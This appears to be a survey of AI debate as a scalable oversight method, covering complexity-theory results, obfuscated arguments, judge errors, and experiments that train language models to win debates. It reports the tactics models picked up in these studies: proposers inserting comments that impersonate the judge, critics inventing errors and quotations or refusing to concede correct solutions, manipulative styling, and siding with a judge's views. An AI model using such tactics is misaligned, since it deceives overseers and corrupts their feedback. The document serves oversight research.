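Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, a judge limited to polynomial time can answer the questions in the class P. If a model proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, together they can answer the questions in NP, which is probably a larger class. Irving and colleagues show that a debate with a polynomial number of turns can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially many steps.

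The first debater can win under optimal play exactly when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

Here q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements in turn, and H is the judge's verdict. The formula means that the first debater can make an opening statement such that, whatever the second replies, the first can make another, and so on until the judge accepts. Go has the same structure. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score once two strong players have finished the game.

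The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best statement, which may require unlimited computing power. It also replaces the human judge with an algorithm chosen to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the result as an analogy. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that few problems take the form of a two-player zero-sum game. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a follow-up to the 2018 paper's small image experiment, suggests that the opponent helped mainly by limiting reward hacking, not through the theorem's mechanism.

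### Flaws that neither side can find

The critic in the calculation could find the false line, but debaters can't always do this. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes "obfuscated arguments", in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can tell which step is wrong.

Suppose a number with 600 digits is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest proponent claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that each one contains no factor. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If the critic picks a range, the proponent divides it into ten smaller ones. To win reliably, the critic would have to factor the number.

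Barnes and Christiano think a critic could counter this trick by explaining to the judge that factors are hard to find. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, where the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues from the subclaim to the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

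The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones are often long too, and a dishonest critic can always say there must be a mistake somewhere. Random checks don't help much either, because if one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 100 steps will miss it 90% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can't reliably settle every problem in PSPACE. We can trust their conclusions only for problems in a smaller class called MA, where a debater could write out a complete argument that the judge has time to check.

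The objection also affects which answers debate rewards. A model may answer reliably because it has learned useful concepts from a huge number of examples, as an experienced doctor does. If it can't turn those concepts into steps that a layperson can check, it may lose the debate even though it is right.

### Writing out every step

One reply to obfuscation is to make the proponent write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The critic then points to one step, and the judge checks only that. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that if the argument has T steps, the honest side needs only about T log T steps of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. Obfuscation fails because the critic can go through the steps and predict what a person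 would say about each one.

They also cover judgements that people disagree about. Suppose the models are reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and the proponent leaves out a study, claiming that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes this figure, the judge asks a sample of people. Both debaters contribute to the random numbers that decide uncertain steps, which prevents the trick with the coin tosses.

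This version assumes that small errors don't add up too much. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K points. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps in the argument, which is 1,000 for a million steps.

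Both versions assume that the models can predict human judgements very accurately and that the argument is short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the second assumption is hard to avoid. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, but a person would need another 1,000 steps to verify each one. The full argument has a million steps. If the debate expands only the step that the critic disputes, the total falls to 2,000, but the proponent can then write 1,000 steps that neither model can assess, with one false step among them.

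### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the division into subclaims but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two models repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

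Suppose the prover divides a false claim into four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true, while also stating that they can't all be true. If the prover picks one and says that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. Its average reward is

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

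If all four subclaims had been true, the prover would have gained 0.25 whichever it picked. The estimator can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument by being accurately uncertain about it.

The main theorem guarantees an honest prover a minimum average reward if it can answer all the subclaims and the argument is stable, however much computing power the estimator has. It also guarantees that for any prover, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power that limits the prover's average reward to roughly a multiple of how often the prover answers correctly.

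An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of misjudging each subclaim is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, the conclusion that most studies support it is stable with ρ = 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance that the majority changes. If a conclusion depends on ten steps all being true, ρ is 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, that is about 64 debates for the drug studies and 1,000 for the ten-step argument.

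A prover that is right but has only unstable arguments will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones, and they suggest using a proof assistant for mathematical subclaims. The first version of their paper had an error in the main theorem because of how it defined stability. They corrected the error in July 2026.

The estimator's extra computation also grows very fast with the number of subclaims. One factor in the bound is about 16,000 for four subclaims and 10 billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find it.

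### When the judge makes mistakes

These protocols still depend on human judgement for the final check. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theoretical analysis by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who warn that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They call this "judge hacking".

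A judge's errors are more dangerous in a debate than in an ordinary test because the debaters influence what the judge looks at. Suppose the judge would overlook a mistake in one line out of every 1,000. That error rate is low for lines chosen at random, but a million-line calculation would have about 1,000 places where the judge would miss a mistake, and a dishonest proponent needs only one. Voudouris and co-authors therefore argue that a judge must be reliable on every claim a debater could steer towards, not just accurate on average.

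One proposed remedy is a diverse jury. If seven jurors are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority of them is right 97% of the time. If they all share the same blind spots, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and a debater who can find those blind spots can win every time on the claims they affect. Diverse jurors are less likely to share blind spots, but the jury still fails on any claim that misleads most of them.

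AI jurors may not be diverse enough. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that their errors were strongly correlated and that mixing model families did not make the errors independent. In a first test by Carro and colleagues, no kind of jury made AI judges significantly more accurate.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) describes another approach, which lets the critic rewrite the judge's answers to a small share of questions. The proponent then needs an argument that doesn't depend on a few of the judge's mistakes. This works only if the judge's systematic errors are rare enough to fit within that share.

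### What winning rewards

The theorems describe an equilibrium, in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy, but they do not guarantee that training will reach one. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) uses a learning method that approaches equilibrium in zero-sum games, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why ordinary self-play should do so. They describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a model that starts lying again. The models also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute.

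The result also depends on how the judge scores the debaters. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the judge picks the debater whose probability is more accurate. Whenever the claim is true, a debater that says 99.99% beats one that honestly says 98%. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the honest debater's average penalty is 0.10 and the overconfident debater's is 0.18.

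Even at equilibrium, debate rewards a model for knowing the truth only because that knowledge helps it win. Suppose a false answer rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false. The judge checks one subclaim, and a coin toss decides which debater picks it. The table gives the chance that the debater defending the false answer wins.

| | Opponent knows which subclaim is false | Opponent doesn't know |
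|---|---|---|
| Defender knows which subclaim is false | 50% | 95% |
| Defender doesn't know | 45% | 90% |

Knowing where the flaw is raises the opponent's chance of winning by 45 percentage points. It also raises the defender's by 5 points, because the defender can avoid picking the false subclaim. If the two are copies of the same model, they probably know the same things. The defender then wins much more often with an argument whose flaw neither can find (90%) than with one whose flaw both can find (50%), so the game rewards obfuscation.

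In the original debate game, a model can avoid defending a false answer by choosing the true one, and Irving and colleagues consider it an advantage that no one has to lie. But many experiments assign the sides so that someone always defends the false answer. If one model plays both sides equally often, training rewards it for exposing flaws in half of its debates and for hiding them in the other half.

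## What do models learn when they are trained to win debates?

The theorems about debate don't establish what an ordinary language model learns when training rewards it for winning. In most early experiments, researchers prompted existing models to argue, without any training, and measured whether a judge who read the arguments gave better answers. This was a sensible place to start, because training on a judge's verdicts can reward the truth only if the verdicts depend on what is true.

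### Early debates about a hidden text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted from it, which a program confirmed were genuine. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

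These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the model. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. As the models became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

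*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on nine tasks, including three in which the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat a judge working alone only on tasks with a hidden article. Results on the other tasks, which included mathematics and logic, were mixed. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from the quotations, which gave the judge information it lacked.

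In 2024 Kenton and colleagues also let models choose which answer to defend. A consultant arguing alone convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge rejected more of the wrong choices.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). They trained a small Llama model to debate stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could not read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not improve accuracy. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while the trained consultant quoted less.

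Training taught the debaters to present evidence, but their rebuttals seemed to add little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both sides by models that never saw each other's arguments.

### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did away with the hidden text and measured whether debate training improves a model's own answers. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model does the rating that people do in RLHF. The researchers used competition mathematics so that they could measure accuracy, but debate training made no use of the correct answers. Each debate had three steps:

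1. The proposer writes a solution to a problem.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, and the proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour. The critic gets the rest, so a vote of six to two gives the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

One model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and learned from both. The researchers did not train the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

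Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas with a critic its accuracy stayed near the peak. Developers without correct answers to check against would not know when to stop training, so they could easily end up with a model much less accurate than 72.6%.

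The evidence comes from a few training runs: four with debate, three without and one with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues also used a learning rate four times lower for debate, to keep training stable. A model that changes less at each step may take longer to find a judge's weaknesses, so the lower learning rate could explain some of the stability.

### Imitating the judge

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments impersonating the judge or the critic to its solutions. About 90% of its outputs did this 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

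Such a trick can work on any problem, while a mathematical technique helps only with problems where it applies. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is one reason reward learned from the judge transferred to new problems better than reward learned from correct answers. In terms of the value of information, a fact about the judge may be worth little on each problem but useful on all of them.

The impersonation did not appear in debate training, although the proposer still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The researchers don't know exactly how the critic prevented the worst tricks. Two other ways of helping the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the proposer learned to exploit it faster. The proposer's accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply when it had to write in short numbered steps.

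### Limits on the critic

A critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the proposer's accuracy also collapsed. The main experiments therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, though the critic could reason privately at any length. But a short limit can prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

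The critic pointed out real gaps in solutions, but even with the limit, it also used tactics that had little to do with mathematics, such as complaining about ambiguous wording and writing in bold and capital letters. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem.

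Letting the proposer reply raised this weaker judge's accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge reached without a reply, even though the proposer's replies were also full of capitals and accusations. A reply made no difference with the normal judge.

### Does it help to train the critic?

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this with a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each of 28 questions in programming, logic puzzles and formal proof, it sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used a weaker judge to score every solution-critique pair. Choosing the solutions that scored best imitates training the proposer, and choosing the critiques that lowered the scores most imitates training the critic.

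On the programming questions, when the judge saw no critique, choosing the solutions it rated highest reduced accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique corrected this, but choosing the most damaging critiques gave no detectable further benefit, so a fixed critic might be enough.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, and they consider it essential to train both roles together. The two results may be compatible. Choosing among existing solutions can't produce a trick that the model would almost never try, but training can make a rare trick common, even without months of small updates. A fixed critic may be adequate until the proposer learns something that the critic can't answer.

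### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the correct answers to set its reward. They rewarded one version for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and another when its argument led the judge to the correct verdict. The first learned to classify solutions reasonably well, but the second improved only slowly.

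The model could therefore learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it struggled to learn how to use that information to influence the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too random to teach the critic much.

Suppose half of all solutions are right. A critic rewarded for classifying them correctly averages 0.5 by guessing and 1 by knowing the truth, so the knowledge raises its reward by 0.5. Now suppose the critic is rewarded when a judge reaches the right verdict. If the judge is right 70% of the time without help, and a truthful critique corrects one in ten of its mistakes, the same knowledge raises the critic's reward by only 0.03, from 0.70 to 0.73.

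In an actual debate, the critic has even less reason to be truthful, because it earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution.

### Different incentives for proposer and critic

Suppose 30% of solutions are wrong, and the critic's average reward depends on its critique as follows:

| Critique | Solution is wrong | Solution is right |
|---|---|---|
| Points out a real error | 0.8 | not possible |
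| Invents an error | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Says there is no error | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A critic that points out real errors and otherwise admits that it has found none earns 0.31 on average. One that never checks the solution and always invents an error earns 0.36. The best policy is to point out real errors where they exist and invent them elsewhere, which earns 0.45. The game therefore rewards the critic both for finding mistakes and for hiding that a solution is right.

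Kenton and colleagues saw this happen even though their usual prompt told the critic that its primary duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely conceded. Critics prompted only to give the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

The proposer has a better incentive to track the truth. Against the best critic in the example, a right solution earns 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2, so the proposer gains 0.5 by being right. The gain is still 0.2 against a critic that always invents errors, because invented errors are less convincing when the solution is right. If they were equally convincing against every solution, the proposer would gain nothing by being right. This may be why accuracy collapsed when the critic had no word limit and won almost every time.

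Kenton and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Wells and co-authors (2026) also trained a model on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic again became less honest, learning to win with spurious attacks. The model had nearly mastered the problems before training, so the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

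Kenton and colleagues also instructed the players to mislead. A proposer told to give wrong answers learned from the reward to ignore the instruction, and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The reward did not correct a critic told to mislead the weakened judge, which kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training.

Debate training can reward a proposer for being right even when the judge is weaker than the proposer. It rewards a critic for knowing where a solution goes wrong, but not for accurately reporting whether the solution is wrong.

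Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They plan to use only the proposer's first answer after training, and they compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues for a client, guilty or not. Their argument is strongest if the roles stay separate, but here both roles share the same weights, and a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can start to misbehave elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work, so we don't know whether the critic's habits would carry over to the model's other tasks.

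### When does a critique help an AI judge?

Both players' incentives depend on how the judge responds to a critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's answer. In the baseline, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

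The table shows the change in the judge's score, which weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. It also shows the share of correct verdicts in which, according to a review of the transcripts, the judge checked the answer for itself.

| Debater and judge | Change in judge's score with critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
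| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the other two pairs, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge often just summarised the critique.

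Debate doesn't always help when the debater is better at checking answers than at producing them. All five pairs had such a debater, but debate helped in only three. With so few pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability, because the three successful pairs were also the most capable.

When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, an error that would teach a proposer to be persuasive instead of right. Nearly all of this benefit came from the first critique. Further rounds of argument left between 94% and 99% of verdicts unchanged. Those rounds might still matter in training, where a proposer has time to learn how to get around a single critique.

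### People as judges

People may make better use of a debate than some AI judges do. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues asked people about scientific and technological developments that few would know well, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general view of the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance variation.

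The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while most of the other leading models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The leading models could already answer most of the questions correctly before the debate, so they had less to gain than people did, but this doesn't explain why a debate made Gemma so much worse.

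The human judges were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate. Combining their votes in small groups, with more weight for confident members, raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) found a smaller benefit from debate on a subject where people already had strong opinions. Judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream science on COVID-19, assessed claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Judges with mainstream views also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often after debate, in 8.6% of sessions compared with 22.9% for consultancy.

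These debaters were not trained to exploit the people judging them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* suggests what debaters might learn from such training. The researchers wrote debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches in a manipulative style, for example by adding needless jargon, extra length or fallacies, without changing the facts of the story.

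Among 369 people, the manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. No tactic had a statistically significant effect on its own. People were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%).

The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of a typical manipulation, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. But the figure may understate the effect of tactics learned in training, because the researchers told the models which tactics to use, while training could select whatever works best on a particular judge. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment came to use bold type and capitals without anyone suggesting them.

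### Arguing for what one believes

The case for debate would be stronger if models were naturally more persuasive when they believed what they were saying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They treated a model's answer as its belief if it stayed the same when they reworded the question. They had four models argue both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four won more often when they argued for the side they believed.

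But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which ones the models believed, it rated the arguments against their beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Better arguments therefore don't seem to explain the wins. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' opinions. It tended to favour the same side of a question whichever models were arguing, giving its most common verdict about 85% of the time. If so, a model arguing for its own view would usually also be arguing for the judge's.

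The models also adapted to the judge when they could choose a side. They often defended the judge's view over their own if the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with them, but rarely abandoned their own view without such a description. These questions had no correct answers to check against, so the experiment couldn't test whether the truth has an advantage in debate. It does show that models may choose the position they expect to win with over the one they believe, even before any training on verdicts.
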